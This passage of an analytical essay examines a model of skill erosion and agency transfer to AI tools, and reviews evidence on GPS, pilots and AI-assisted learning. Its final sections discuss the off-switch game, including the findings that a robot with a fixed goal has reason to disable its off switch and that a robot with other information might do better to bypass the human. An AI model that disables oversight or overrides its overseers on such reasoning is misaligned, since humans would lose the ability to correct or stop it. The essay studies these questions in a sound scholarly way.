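He also predicts that adults who learned arithmetic at school will keep it, but this prediction has the same problem. It relies on the threshold of 0.87, which he calculated for a fully transparent tool, and a calculator is no more transparent than satellite navigation. If the calculator is opaque, his model implies that these adults will lose the skill too.

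### Dependence across a population

Krakauer also applies the idea to a population in which each person either internalises a task or outsources it to a tool. The fraction who internalise it, y, changes according to

dy/dt = y(1 − y)(V_O − V_I)

where V_O is the cost of outsourcing and V_I the cost of internalising. People move toward whichever is cheaper.

In one of his examples, internalising always costs 11.2 units, of which 10 are the cost of learning. Outsourcing costs 1.6 if the tool works and 14 if it fails. He assumes that people give extra weight to the bad outcome, so with a probability of failure q, the cost of outsourcing is

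V_O = (1/ρ) log[(1 − q)e^(1.6ρ) + q e^(14ρ)]

with ρ = 0.5 measuring their aversion to risk. He also assumes that q rises in step with y, from 0 when nobody has internalised the task to 0.6 when everybody has.

If everyone outsources, nobody has a reason to learn the task, because the tool never fails and outsourcing costs only 1.6. Once everyone has learned it, the tool fails 60% of the time and outsourcing costs about 13, so nobody has a reason to start outsourcing. Both states are stable, and with these numbers the tipping point between them comes when about 41% of people have internalised the task. A society could therefore remain dependent on the tool even if its members would be better off with widespread competence, because no individual gains by learning first.

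This result depends heavily on the assumption about failures. Krakauer justifies it by arguing that a tool becomes less reliable when few people use it. That is plausible for a bus service, which gets worse as people buy cars, but some tools need skilled people to maintain them and catch their errors, and would fail more often as competence disappeared. Reversing the assumption removes both stable extremes. When competence became rare, failures would rise and some people would find it worth learning, so the population would settle at a mixture of competent people and people who rely on the tool. The result also depends on attitudes to risk. If people averaged the costs, outsourcing would cost about 9 even with the tool failing 60% of the time, and universal competence would not last.

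Krakauer grades the evidence for the population model as strong, but the work he cites, by the economists Acemoglu and Restrepo, describes how automation moves tasks from labour to capital. It doesn't show that a population has two stable levels of skill or that it can tip from one to the other.

### How fast unused skills fade

Skill erosion is the best-measured part of the theory. *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998) pooled 189 data points from 53 articles on people who had learned something and then stopped using it. Their performance was almost unchanged immediately after training, but after more than a year without use it had fallen by 1.4 standard deviations, a very large drop. Cognitive skills faded faster than physical ones. Krakauer fitted a curve to this trend and found that half of the eventual loss came within about 48 days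 for cognitive skills and 106 days for physical ones.

Later reviews found slower or less regular decay. *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025) draws on 1,344 effect sizes from 457 reports, all on skills that involve some movement. People lost half of their training gains after about 6.5 months when researchers scored accuracy, and after about 13 months when they scored speed. This is slightly different from Krakauer's measure, which is the time to reach half of the eventual loss. *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training* reports a smaller average loss in workplace training, 0.38 standard deviations across 111 effects, and no clear linear relationship between the loss and time without practice.

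Skills fade without use, although estimates of the rate vary a lot. These reviews mostly cover people who stopped doing a task, whereas Krakauer's erosion term describes people who keep doing it with a tool and may still learn something from watching the tool work. His thresholds depend on how quickly people lose skill compared with how quickly they build it, and the reviews cover only the rate of loss.

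### Drivers and pilots

GPS navigation is Krakauer's main example of an opaque tool. He relies on Dahmani and Bohbot's (2020) *Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation*, a study of 50 regular drivers in Montreal. The drivers navigated virtual mazes without help, and those with more lifetime GPS experience tended to do slightly worse on several measures. About three years later, 13 of them returned for a second test. Those who had used GPS more in the meantime had declined more on one part of a maze task (a correlation of −0.68) and in drawing a map of a maze (−0.52).

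The follow-up is too small to be strong evidence that spatial memory declines in proportion to use, although Krakauer cites it as such. It was unplanned, most of the original drivers did not return, and only 7 of the 22 correlations between navigation habits and changes in performance were statistically significant. When Dahmani and Bohbot combined both parts of the maze task, the correlation with hours of use shrank to −0.15, with an interval from −0.72 to 0.50. They found no sign that people with a poor sense of direction simply used the devices more, but they relied on people's own ratings of their sense of direction.

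A wider review, *GPS use and navigation ability* (Miola, Muffato and colleagues, 2024), found weaker evidence of harm across 23 studies, 69% of which it rated at moderate to high risk of bias. People who used satellite navigation more knew their surroundings a little less well (a correlation of −0.18) and reported a poorer sense of direction (−0.25). But they were no worse at finding their way (a correlation of 0.07 in their favour, which was not significant). Wayfinding is the closest of these measures to what Krakauer means by competence, so this result counts against his best-known example.

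Aviation provides better evidence on the role of practice. *Flying the Needles* (Haslbeck and Hoermann, 2016) tested 126 airline pilots on an instrument approach flown by hand. Long-haul pilots, who make only a few flights a month and use automation intensively, flew it less accurately than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted performance better than total flying experience or time since flight school. This fits Krakauer's first equation, in which competence depends on the steps people currently do themselves, not on how much they did long ago. But the study cannot separate the effect of the autopilot from the effect of flying less often.

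Automation seems to affect some flying skills more than others. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, put 16 Boeing 747 pilots in a simulator and switched off different systems. The pilots could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft fairly well, even though only 2 of the 16 ever practised with all the aids turned off. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as tracking their position without a map display or noticing that an instrument had failed. When navigating without the flight computer, they missed 5 of 32 assigned altitudes by more than 300 feet, and those five misses averaged over 4,600 feet.

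Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying did worse on these cognitive tasks. Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots may keep such skills if they stay actively engaged in supervising the automation. Krakauer's model allows for this, because he counts checked steps as the person's own. But counting them this way makes reliance hard to measure, because an observer can record whether the computer or the pilot calculated the descent, but not whether the pilot was following along.

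### Learning with AI

Most research on AI and skill examines people who are still learning. In the high school experiment described earlier, Bastani and colleagues found that unrestricted AI improved students' performance during practice by 48% but reduced it on the later exam by 17%. Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026) cite those figures in *Faster Completion, Less Learning* and look for the same pattern outside the laboratory, in 3.2 million interactions with an online mathematics platform between 2015 and 2025.

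Rismanchian and colleagues compared word problems, which a student can paste into a chatbot, with problems that require manipulating a graph on the screen. In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, the time college students spent on word problems fell by 26.9% relative to graph problems. It fell by 31.3% among high school students and did not fall among ten-year-olds. To find out whether students were learning less, the researchers looked at questions that the platform assigned at random during supervised tests. The odds of a correct answer to a word problem fell by 25% relative to graph problems on these tests, but rose by 85% on unsupervised tests.

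That reversal is hard to explain without AI, since a change in the curriculum or the students should have moved both results in the same direction. The supervised result is much less precise than the study-time numbers because it comes from only 6,698 answers, and the fall in odds could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 44%. The researchers also could not see which students had used a chatbot.

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) ran a randomised trial with 52 mostly junior software developers who all used Python regularly. Each developer completed two tasks using a Python library they did not know, and half had an AI assistant that could write the code. All of them then took a quiz without AI. The developers who had used the assistant averaged 50%, while those who had coded by hand averaged 67%, and the gap was largest on questions about finding errors. The assistant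 group finished the tasks only about two minutes sooner, a difference that could have been due to chance.

How the developers used the assistant seems to have mattered more than whether they had it. According to Anthropic, whose researchers ran the trial, the seven people who asked it only conceptual questions and wrote the code themselves averaged 65% on the quiz, almost as high as the group without AI. The four who had it do everything averaged 39%. These groups are tiny and people chose how to work, so the better scores might reflect who they were. But the pattern matches Krakauer's distinction between steps people do themselves and steps they hand to a tool.

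These studies show people failing to build a skill, which is different from losing one they had. The main evidence that AI erodes established skills is the before-and-after comparison of endoscopists described earlier. Yuichi Mori, who worked on that study, says in Scientific American that more studies are needed to confirm the effect. Any loss is also likely to be narrow. Cash and colleagues point out that training on a mental task improves performance on that task but does little for general ability, which suggests that giving up a task would do little damage to general ability either.

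### The 400,000 coding sessions

Krakauer also cites an analysis of roughly 400,000 coding sessions, but his citation combines two different studies. He reports that the analysis distinguishes a learning pattern from a delegation pattern, and that delegation is fast and has few errors but leaves people with "the least independent understanding". A single study of that size with this finding would be by far the largest piece of evidence for his theory.

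*How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills*, which he lists in his references, is Anthropic's account of the trial with 52 developers. The delegation pattern also comes from that trial and describes the four people who had the assistant do everything. They were fast and made few errors. Four others, who kept asking the assistant to fix or check their code, understood less and averaged only 24% on the quiz.

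Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers 400,000 sessions from about 235,000 people who used its coding tool between October 2025 and April 2026. It records who made the decisions in each session and whether the work succeeded. It did not test what anyone had learned or could do without the tool, so it provides no evidence that delegation erodes skill.

If anything, the sessions raise a problem for Krakauer's model. In his simulation of a collapse, performance with the tool stays high while unaided competence disappears. Anthropic found that people who seemed to be novices at a task had verified success in 15% of sessions, compared with 28% to 33% for those with intermediate or greater expertise. This compares different people rather than following the same people as they lose a skill, and an AI model judged their expertise from the transcripts. Still,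 it suggests that people who lose a skill may also get worse at using the tool. They would then have a reason to notice the loss, which Krakauer's model leaves out.

### Whether the tipping points exist

Nobody has shown that people's skills behave the way the thresholds imply. Krakauer acknowledges that the evidence for two stable states is only correlational, and he proposes an experiment. Researchers would make a tool increasingly available to a group of people until their unaided performance collapsed, then make it less available again, testing them without it at each stage. If he is right, people would remain dependent at levels of availability where they had previously been competent. There would be no hysteresis if they regained the skill at the same level at which they had lost it. He cites no study that has done this, and the studies on drivers, pilots and students were not designed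 to.

The thresholds of 0.38 and 0.87 come entirely from the parameters Krakauer chose, and he says the exact values are not important. But whether there are any thresholds at all also depends on how abruptly he assumes people turn to the tool as their competence falls. He sets this steepness at 12. If it were 6, with his other values unchanged, the equations would have only one equilibrium at each level of availability. Competence would still fall as the tool became easier to use, but it would do so smoothly and recover along the same path. The experiments he cites show that people offload more when a tool is available and that offloading once makes them more likely to do it again. They do not show that people switch as sharply as the model requires.

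Researchers could test whether a person switches sharply to a tool at a particular level of competence without waiting for anyone's skills to collapse. They would need to measure how often the same person uses the tool at different levels of competence, because averaging across people with different thresholds would make even sharp switches look gradual.

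## Why an uncertain goal may pass the choice to the tool

Krakauer supports his claim about agency transfer with a short proof that, if the tool is more capable than the human, the task will finish soonest when the tool controls both the goal and the method.

### The condition for a transfer

Krakauer scores the person, h, and the tool, t, on memory, operations and policy, and writes these capacities as c_M, c_O and c_Π. The tool becomes the agent when

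H(G) > 0, c_M(t) ≥ c_M(h), c_O(t) ≥ c_O(h), c_Π(t) > c_Π(h)

The person is unsure of the goal, and the tool is at least her equal in memory and operations and has a better policy.

The policy score combines how fast a party reduces uncertainty about the goal with how well it selects steps, but Krakauer doesn't explain how to add them up. An AI system might be excellent at planning a job search and poor at guessing which job would suit the woman with the biology degree. If its planning outweighs its guessing in the total, then under the condition it also chooses her career, although she is the better judge of that. Separate scores for goal and path would solve the problem, but the tool might then choose only the path, as satellite navigation does.

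### Why the more capable party finishes sooner

The proof treats a task as a series of steps between states, some unfinished and some finished. A matrix Q lists the probability of moving, in one step, from each unfinished state to each unfinished state. The expected number of steps to the finish, from every possible starting point, is then

T = (I − Q)⁻¹1

where I is the identity matrix and 1 is a column of ones. The formula follows from a simple observation. From any unfinished state, the expected wait is one step plus the average wait from wherever that step leads, so T = 1 + QT. Solving for T gives the formula.

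The same quantity equals the sum 1 + Q1 + Q²1 + Q³1 + …, where the term Qᵏ1 gives the probability that the task is still unfinished after k steps. If there is only one unfinished state and each attempt succeeds half the time, Q is ½ and the sum is 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, which equals 2.

Krakauer assumes that greater capacity never raises an entry of Q, because it shifts probability from the unfinished states to the finish. If no entry of Q rises, no entry of any higher power of Q rises either, so no term in the sum can grow and T cannot get longer. The tool has at least as much of every capacity as the person, so it is never slower.

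The algebra is right, but the assumption about Q excludes a lot of ordinary planning, which moves a task from one unfinished state to a more promising one. Suppose the woman must qualify before she can apply for jobs. She has a 10% chance of qualifying each month and, once qualified, a 50% chance of finding work each month, so she should expect to wait 12 months. A better course raises her monthly chance of qualifying to 50% and cuts the expected wait to 4 months. Krakauer's proof doesn't cover this improvement, because it comes from raising the probability of moving between two unfinished states, "unqualified" and "qualified".

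It would be enough to make the weaker assumption that greater capacity moves probability only toward states with a shorter expected wait. That is reasonable for most tasks, and T still cannot get longer. A smaller gap remains, because the proof shows only that the tool is never slower. If the tool would take just as long, the proof gives no reason to prefer it, but Krakauer gives it the policy anyway.

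### A worked example

Suppose again that the woman is considering four careers, each equally likely to be the right one, so her uncertainty is 2 bits. After thinking it over, she would pick the right one with probability 0.4, while the AI system would pick it with probability 0.8. An attempt at the right career succeeds half the time, and an attempt at a wrong one never does. Each attempt starts with a new choice. These invented numbers illustrate what the proof compares and what it omits.

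| Who chooses the career | Chance of choosing the right one | Chance that an attempt succeeds | Expected attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person alone | 0.40 | 0.20 | 5 |
| The tool alone | 0.80 | 0.40 | 2.5 |
| The person, after reading the tool's ranking | 0.78 | 0.39 | About 2.6 |

In the proof, Krakauer picks the faster of the first two arrangements and leaves out the shared one in the last row, where the woman reads the system's ranking and then decides for herself. Out of 100 such choices, the system would have been right 80 times. Suppose she wrongly overrules it in 5 of those 80 cases and correctly overrules it in 3 of the other 20. She would then be right 78 times.

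The tool alone is still the fastest, but only by about 0.06 of an attempt. If an attempt takes six months, keeping the final decision adds about 12 days to a search that would otherwise last 15 months. She still gets 97% of the time savings she would get by letting the tool choose, so almost all of the benefit comes from its information rather than from handing over the decision.

Shared control can also be the best option. If she overruled only 3 good recommendations and corrected 8 bad ones, she would be right 85% of the time and need about 2.4 attempts. That could easily happen if she knows something about herself that she never told the system. If she often overruled it wrongly, she would need closer to 5 attempts. Whether a person should defer to a better-informed tool depends on this balance between corrections and mistakes, which the off-switch game examines from the tool's side.

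The example also depends on her choosing afresh on each attempt. If she kept her first choice forever, a wrong choice would never lead to success, so the expected number of attempts would be infinite whether she or the system chose. Hitting time could not rank the two, even though an 80% chance of being right is better than 40%. Real careers are in between, since people change course but often take years to do it.

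### Testing the premises

Laid out in full, the argument is:

1. The person is uncertain which goal is right.
2. The tool is at least as good as the person at memory and operations, and better at policy.
3. A more capable holder of the policy reaches the goal at least as soon.
4. The policy goes to whichever party would reach the goal sooner.
5. The tool therefore holds the policy, which by Krakauer's definition makes it the agent.

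With the proof repaired, the claim about capacity and speed is sound. The comparison of memory and operations matters less than it seems, because a person who holds the policy can still use the tool for both, as the man splitting the restaurant bill did. Most of the dispute is about whether the policy goes to the faster party and what the person's uncertainty contributes.

Krakauer writes that the open policy register "will be claimed by the transducer that can resolve the goal", but he doesn't say who allocates it. If he means that an agent must be the faster party, then a woman who ignores the system and slowly chooses for herself is not the agent of her own choice. That is absurd, and it contradicts his definition of the agent as the holder of the policy.

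He might instead mean that the faster party ought to choose. That would make sense for a search party, but parents who let a child plan a Saturday do so because they want the child to choose, even though they know they could plan it faster. Someone who wants to work out her own career has a similar reason to accept a few more attempts. Finally, he might mean that competition tends to put the faster party in charge, whether or not it should be. That is an empirical claim, and the proof doesn't support it.

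The proof doesn't use the person's uncertainty, H(G) > 0, either. Krakauer fixes the goal states in advance, and Q already contains the probabilities of reaching them. If the person knew the goal perfectly, the same algebra would still show that a more capable tool reaches it at least as soon. Uncertainty matters only because Krakauer stipulates that the policy stays where it is when somebody supplies the goal, so the question of who should hold the policy arises only when nobody has supplied the goal.

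In the worked example, uncertainty matters because choosing a goal is separate from pursuing it. If the woman knew the right career, she would need 2 attempts, and no tool could reduce that number by choosing for her. A proof would come much closer to Krakauer's verbal claim if it gave each candidate goal its own matrix and a probability that each party would choose that goal.

The uncertainty also has to last. Suppose a drone finds a missing walker in the second of four valleys and reports this to the leader of the search. Her uncertainty falls to zero, so the proposed condition for the drone being the agent no longer holds, and she can direct the rescue herself. Krakauer's methods section refers to a "persistently uncertain goal". For a goal to stay uncertain, the person must be unable to judge what the tool reports or must keep running into new uncertainties, as someone who faces a new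 career decision every few years might.

### Missing facts and unknown preferences

The woman's two bits of uncertainty could mean that she lacks a fact about the world, does not know her own settled preferences, or has not yet formed the values that would make one career right for her. H(G) is the same in all three cases, but what a tool can do for her differs.

Krakauer's argument fits best when the uncertainty comes from missing facts. Suppose someone choosing among the four careers wants a secure job within an hour of home and doesn't know which career offers one. That question has an answer, and an AI system with data on vacancies is likely to find it before she does. But she gives up very little agency by relying on the system, since she set the standard that the answer has to meet.

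Unknown preferences are harder for a tool to deal with, because the evidence is inside the person. Most formal work on helpful machines, including *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), avoids the problem by assuming that the human knows the objective and the robot has to infer it. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) instead models a person who is still finding out what she likes, and gives the example of someone trying different ways of organising her desk.

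A multi-armed bandit is a standard model of learning by trial, named after a row of slot machines with unknown payouts. In the assistive version, the person suggests an option each round, and the robot sees the suggestion and decides which option to try. Only the person observes how good the result is. If she already knows what she wants and only occasionally suggests the wrong option, the robot can copy her most frequent suggestion, and the expected total reward lost to its mistakes stays finite however many rounds they play. If she is still learning, the same robot can fail badly, because she may settle early on a mediocre option, the robot may mistake this for her real preference, and the two can then keep choosing it forever.

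A robot that expects the person to be learning can do much better. It first makes her try a range of options, then watches what she suggests and uses what it has learned. Chan and colleagues also found that a person who learns well alone isn't always the best partner. Suppose each result is either good or bad, and she repeats an option after a good result and switches at random after a bad one. By herself she would never settle on the best option. But the robot can infer from each suggestion whether she liked the last result, so the pair can perform as well as the best possible learner who sees the results directly.

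This undermines Krakauer's comparison of two separate policy scores. The robot cannot identify the best option alone because it never sees a result, and the person in this example cannot settle on it alone because she learns badly. Together they do as well as anyone could. The ability to work out the goal therefore belongs to the pair and depends on how well she communicates.

In this arrangement the robot picks every option that the pair tries, so the person isn't necessarily in charge. She could do equally well by using one suggestion to mean "good" and another to mean "bad", with no view about what to try next. Krakauer could fairly describe her as the robot's sensor. She still sets the standard of success, since the system is working toward results that she likes.

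### Whether anyone can know beforehand

In some choices, even the person has no results to judge by. The philosopher L. A. Paul (2015) argues in *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting* that someone deciding whether to have a first child cannot choose rationally by imagining what it would be like. In decision theory, people multiply the value of each outcome by its probability. But becoming a parent is unlike anything she has experienced, so she cannot assign a value to it beforehand. Rules for choosing without known probabilities don't help, because they need values too. For example, she can't follow a rule to avoid the worst outcome until she knows which outcome is worst.

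Paul doesn't think other people's reports solve this. She compares parenthood to Vegemite, whose taste nobody can know from a description. A prospective parent might correctly guess the value of parenthood, but only by luck.

Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa (2015), in *Expecting the Unexpected*, reply that a person can estimate how good an experience would be without knowing what it is like. Most people have never spent a year in solitary confinement but can tell that it would be bad. They imagine a fairground closet that gives each visitor an extremely rare experience. If thousands of people have gone in and all of them valued it, a newcomer has excellent reason to expect that she will too. If half the people who try durian enjoy it and half find it nauseating, someone who has never tried it can put her chance of enjoying it at 50%. They add that Paul's argument would rule out far too much.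 Accepting a first date carries a small chance of parenthood, so the argument would also make it impossible to decide rationally whether to accept one.

The reply is convincing for experiences that don't change a person's tastes, and it supports Krakauer's case. If reports are good evidence, a system that draws on millions of them may be a better source on a career than someone who has never tried it. In *Human in the Loop!*, the philosopher Ruth Chang imagines such a career app, which shows its user how many people with a similar psychological profile succeeded in law and how many in graphic design.

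Paul's other point is harder to answer with reports. She thinks having a child often gives a person a new experience and also replaces their core preferences. Edna Ullmann-Margalit describes such a case in *Big Decisions* (2006). A man hesitated to have children because all his friends had become boring after having them. He eventually had a child, became boring in the way he had feared, and was happy. Ullmann-Margalit asks how anyone could judge whether he chose rightly, and on whose behalf they would be answering.

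A tool that collected reports from his friends would have correctly predicted that he would be happy. But he already believed that parents were happy, and he didn't want to become someone who was happy in that way. The prediction settles his question only if his later values count for more than his earlier ones, and no number of reports can establish that. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) describes the philosopher Richard Pettigrew's proposal to weight the values of a person's past, present and future selves. Someone would still have to choose those weights.

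### When the values do not exist yet

The problem is more fundamental if the person has no settled values for either self to apply. *Transformative Decisions and Their Discontents* (McCoy and Ullman, 2019) raises the possibility that people facing such decisions have no preferences to base them on.

Chang gives a reason to think this is common, even in choices that won't transform the person making them. In *Hard Choices* (2017), she considers someone who could become a lawyer or a philosopher. Law offers security, philosophy offers intellectual excitement, and neither career seems better overall for that person. If the two were exactly equal, a slightly higher salary in law would make law the better choice. Usually it doesn't, so they aren't equal either. Chang calls such options "on a par", meaning they are very different in kind but in the same neighbourhood of value.

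She denies that more information would always help. People choosing between lemon sorbet and apple pie can taste both, and they are the authority on which tastes better to them now. They may still find that neither tastes better, even after adding a little cream to the pie. The choice is hard because of how the options compare, and there is no hidden ranking for them to find.

Chang holds that a person in this position can create a reason by committing to something. If she commits to intellectual excitement, that may give her most reason to choose philosophy. Someone else with the same options might commit to security and have most reason to choose law. People can also drift, taking the easiest path or the one that pleases their parents without committing to it, and Chang suspects that many law students did this. Chang considers drifting rational too, but thinks that people make themselves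 who they are partly by committing.

Chang mentions that other philosophers, including John Broome, think it can be indeterminate which option in a hard choice is better. It matters little for Krakauer's argument which view is right, since on either view there is no best option for a tool to discover. His argument would require hard choices to be cases of ignorance. Some surely are, and a person often can't tell whether she lacks information or there is nothing more to know.

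His measure of uncertainty does not distinguish between these either. Suppose the woman would come to value whichever of the four careers she entered. The system recommends hospital data analysis, she accepts, and her uncertainty falls from 2 bits to zero. Two years later she is content, and it looks as if the system identified the right goal, but it would have looked that way whichever career it had recommended. In the worked example, the chance of choosing a right career becomes 1 for the system, the woman and a coin, and each needs 2 attempts. The tool is no more accurate than the others, so hitting time gives no reason to let it choose.

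Krakauer measures a party's capacity by how quickly it reduces uncertainty about the goal. A system that gives one confident answer would score well even if the answer was arbitrary. A friend who asked a person what she cared about might leave her less certain for a month, and would score badly even if she ended up with a goal she stood behind. When values are still forming, this measure rewards a tool for ending the process early.

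Existing AI systems may be badly suited to detecting when an uncertain goal has passed the choice to them. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, argues that agents built to optimise several objectives at once cannot recognise when their options are incommensurable, meaning no common scale measures them. Such a system might rank four careers from best to worst even when none is best. Chang proposes designing machines that recognise hard choices and involve a person in making them.

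In the model in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, people did worse the more strongly assistants anchored them to their earlier preferences. Faster updating reduced the harm, but an assistant that updates quickly may be learning preferences that it helped to produce. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that AI systems already help form what people want, so designers should govern this influence as well as ask whether a system satisfies its users.

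The woman can still make the system's suggestion her own. In Chang's account, a commitment depends on her will, not on who first thought of the option. If she reads the plan and commits herself to helping hospitals use their data, she has done what Chang believes machines cannot do, according to the *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium* from Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI. If she follows the plan because it was there, she has drifted. She could also learn what she wants from her disappointment on reading it. Ullmann-Margalit quotes a poem by Piet Hein that advises undecided people to toss a coin, because while it is in the air they will notice which result they are hoping for.

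### How the choice could drift to the tool

Krakauer's best reply is to drop the idea that anything assigns the policy and argue that competition rewards speed. For example, one company's managers might deliberate among themselves and need five attempts on average to find a product that sells, while a competitor that adopts whatever its AI system recommends needs two and a half. Investors would move their money to the competitor and managers elsewhere would copy it, so the choice of goals would pass to the tool across the industry without anyone deciding that it should.

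Krakauer's population model contains a mechanism like this, in which people move to whichever way of working requires fewer resources. He applies it to learning skills, but he also argues that outsourcing a very complex policy requires fewer resources than learning it. Chang doubts that any government or organisation could ensure worldwide that machines remain aids to human decisions. Social media algorithms already choose what news people read, and banks' algorithms have for years determined who qualifies for a mortgage.

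Shared control weakens this reply. A company whose managers decide after reading the system's ranking would need about 2.6 attempts, which makes it only 2.6% slower (calculated before rounding) than a company that lets the system decide. That difference would matter in few markets. The managers are more likely to be replaced because of the time they take than because of their mistakes. If every review makes an attempt a fifth longer, their company becomes 23% slower than the one that skips the review. Competition should therefore remove people soonest where attempts are short and human decisions take up much of the time, as in the trading systems that Gwern described, and much later where a single attempt takes years.

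Individuals face less of this pressure and may want advice that helps them test a decision before they make it. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), participants could choose which AI adviser to ask. They chose an adviser that shared their reasons but not their decision 10.1 percentage points more often than one that shared only their decision, and 8.3 points more often than one that shared both. These choices are consistent with wanting to test a decision, although participants might have had other motives.

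Competition also doesn't guarantee that a tool will pursue the right goal. Krakauer's proof fixes the goal at the start, so a tool cannot finish sooner by switching to an easier one. A market doesn't fix the goal. Suppose one of the four careers accepts 90% of applicants and the others accept half. A career service whose reputation depends on how soon its clients find work would do best to send everyone into the easy career. Clients would need about 1.1 attempts on average, including those for whom it was the wrong career.

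## When a better-informed helper should defer

Krakauer gives the choice to whichever party would finish sooner. AI safety researchers have studied the same choice by asking when a system that may know more than a person should still leave the final decision to her. Their best-known model is the off-switch game, in which a robot can either bypass a human or give her the chance to stop it.

### The off-switch game

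*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) starts from a problem with machines that have fixed goals. A robot whose goal is to fetch coffee cannot do so once it is switched off, so it has a reason to disable its off switch even without an instinct for self-preservation.

They give the robot a different aim, which is to maximise the human's utility, meaning how good the outcome is for her. The robot doesn't know exactly what her utility is. She can't write it down, but she can judge a particular action when she sees it. The robot has one action in mind, worth U to her, and moves first. It can:

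1. act at once without asking, which gives her U;
2. switch itself off, which gives her 0;
3. tell her what it plans and wait, after which she either lets it act (U) or switches it off (0).

If she always judges correctly, she lets the robot act when U is positive and stops it when U is negative. Deferring to her is therefore never worse than the other two moves, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative. Even a robot that is 99% sure its action is good should defer to her, because it gives up nothing if it is right and avoids harm if it is wrong.

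The result holds only because her decision carries information about U. If she pressed the switch at random, the robot would do at least as well by following its own best guess. Asking her doesn't help a robot that is already certain of U, and it hurts if she sometimes makes mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car's task is clear and the toddler is a poor judge of driving, so giving the child an off switch would be irresponsible.

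### How often the human can be wrong

Suppose the action is worth +10 to the human with probability p and −10 otherwise, and she misjudges it with probability e in either case. If the robot acts at once, the average result is

10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10

If the robot defers to her, the action goes ahead when it is good and she judges it correctly, or when it is bad and she misjudges it. The average result is then

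10p(1 − e) − 10(1 − p)e = 10p − 10e

The robot does better by deferring to the human than by acting when her error rate e is below 1 − p, and better than by switching off when e is below p. With p = 0.6, acting is worth 2, so deferring is better than acting only if she errs less than 40% of the time. Deferring is worth 5 if she errs 10% of the time, but only 1.5 if she errs 45% of the time, in which case the robot should act. With p = 0.9, she must err less than 10% of the time for deferring to be better than acting.

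Since 1 − p is the chance that the robot is wrong to act, this rule gives the decision to whichever party is less likely to be mistaken. The rule is surprisingly close to Krakauer's, given that the people who built the model wanted machines to accept human control. A person who cannot tell what she wants has a high e, so this model too can favour leaving the decision to the machine. If the woman with the biology degree can judge a career plan no better than a coin toss, the robot never does better by deferring to her.

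But in this family of models, the robot learns what she wants mainly from what she does. If she doesn't know what she wants, her behaviour is poor evidence, and p should stay close to 0.5. The robot can be confident while she is unsure only if it has other evidence, such as data on vacancies or reports from people like her.

The rule also assumes that good and bad actions matter equally. Suppose the robot is 90% sure that an action is good, a good action is worth 10, and a bad one is worth −50. Acting is worth 4 on average. If the human errs 20% of the time, deferring to her is worth 6.2 on average, even though she is wrong twice as often as the robot. When a mistake would be very harmful, it can make sense for the robot to defer to someone less accurate than itself.

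Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, extend the model to any belief the robot might have and any pattern of human error. They show that five numbers settle the robot's decision: the probability p that the action is good, the average gain G if it is good, the average loss L if it is bad, and the human's chances of judging correctly in each case, r₊ and r₋. The value of deferring to her is

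p r₊ G − (1 − p)(1 − r₋) L

The helper does better by acting than by deferring when the gains the human would wrongly block outweigh the losses she would rightly prevent. The theorem as printed has the wrong probability in the last term, but the proof has the right one.

In the earlier career example, if a right choice is worth 10 and a wrong one −10, the system averages 6 by acting and 5.8 by deferring to the woman. In the version where she corrected it more often than she wrongly overruled it, deferring averages 6.5.

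Separate error rates for good and bad plans also show why a robot shouldn't defer to a person who approves nearly everything regardless of quality. Suppose she approves 95% of plans, whether they are good or bad, and p is 0.6. She makes the right decision on almost every good plan, but her approval carries no information about which plans are good, so the robot gets 1.9 by deferring to her and 2 by acting.

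### Why deference can fade

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also consider a human who makes more mistakes when less is at stake. She lets the robot act with probability

π(U) = 1 / (1 + e^(−U/β))

where e is now the mathematical constant and β measures how error-prone she is. With β = 10, she would wrongly stop an action worth 1 about 48% of the time, but an action worth 50 less than 1% of the time.

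If the robot's belief about U follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the advantage of deferring to her over its next-best move is

Δ = σ² E[π′] − |μ| Pr(C)

Here E[π′] is how steeply her chance of approving rises with U, averaged over the robot's belief, and Pr(C) is the probability that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is the benefit of her knowledge, and the second is what the robot would expect to lose if she overruled it at random.

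As the robot becomes more certain, σ shrinks and the first term disappears. A system that learns about someone for years might therefore have less and less reason to defer to her. Designers could keep the robot artificially uncertain, but that would make it less useful, and the loss grows with the number of actions available. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that a robot should be as uncertain as its evidence warrants. They also acknowledge that in their game, the robot can learn about U only from the human's decision. If it had other sources, it might do better to disable the switch, consult those sources and then decide for itself.

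### When the human cannot compare her options

*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) models how a robot learns a human's preferences. The human compares pairs of options, such as risottos with different amounts of butter. The robot uses her answers to estimate how much she would like any recipe and how uncertain that estimate is. It can then make a new recipe, do nothing, or defer to her.

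The main result still holds if the human makes mistakes. A robot with no uncertainty about her tastes never does best by deferring to her. Benavoli and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations in which the robot saw 30 error-prone comparisons. A robot that kept only its single best estimate, as an ordinary neural network would, never deferred to her, and they recommend against building systems that way. Their result applies to a robot that calculates which move has the highest expected value, but developers can also simply train a system to ask.

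If asking the human takes effort on her part, a robot that is certain of her tastes never defers to her, even if she is a perfect judge. The same paper considers a human who cannot distinguish two options because their values are too close. A robot that knows her tastes exactly should then decide for her. This supports letting the machine choose, but only where the choice hardly matters because the options are almost equally good for her.

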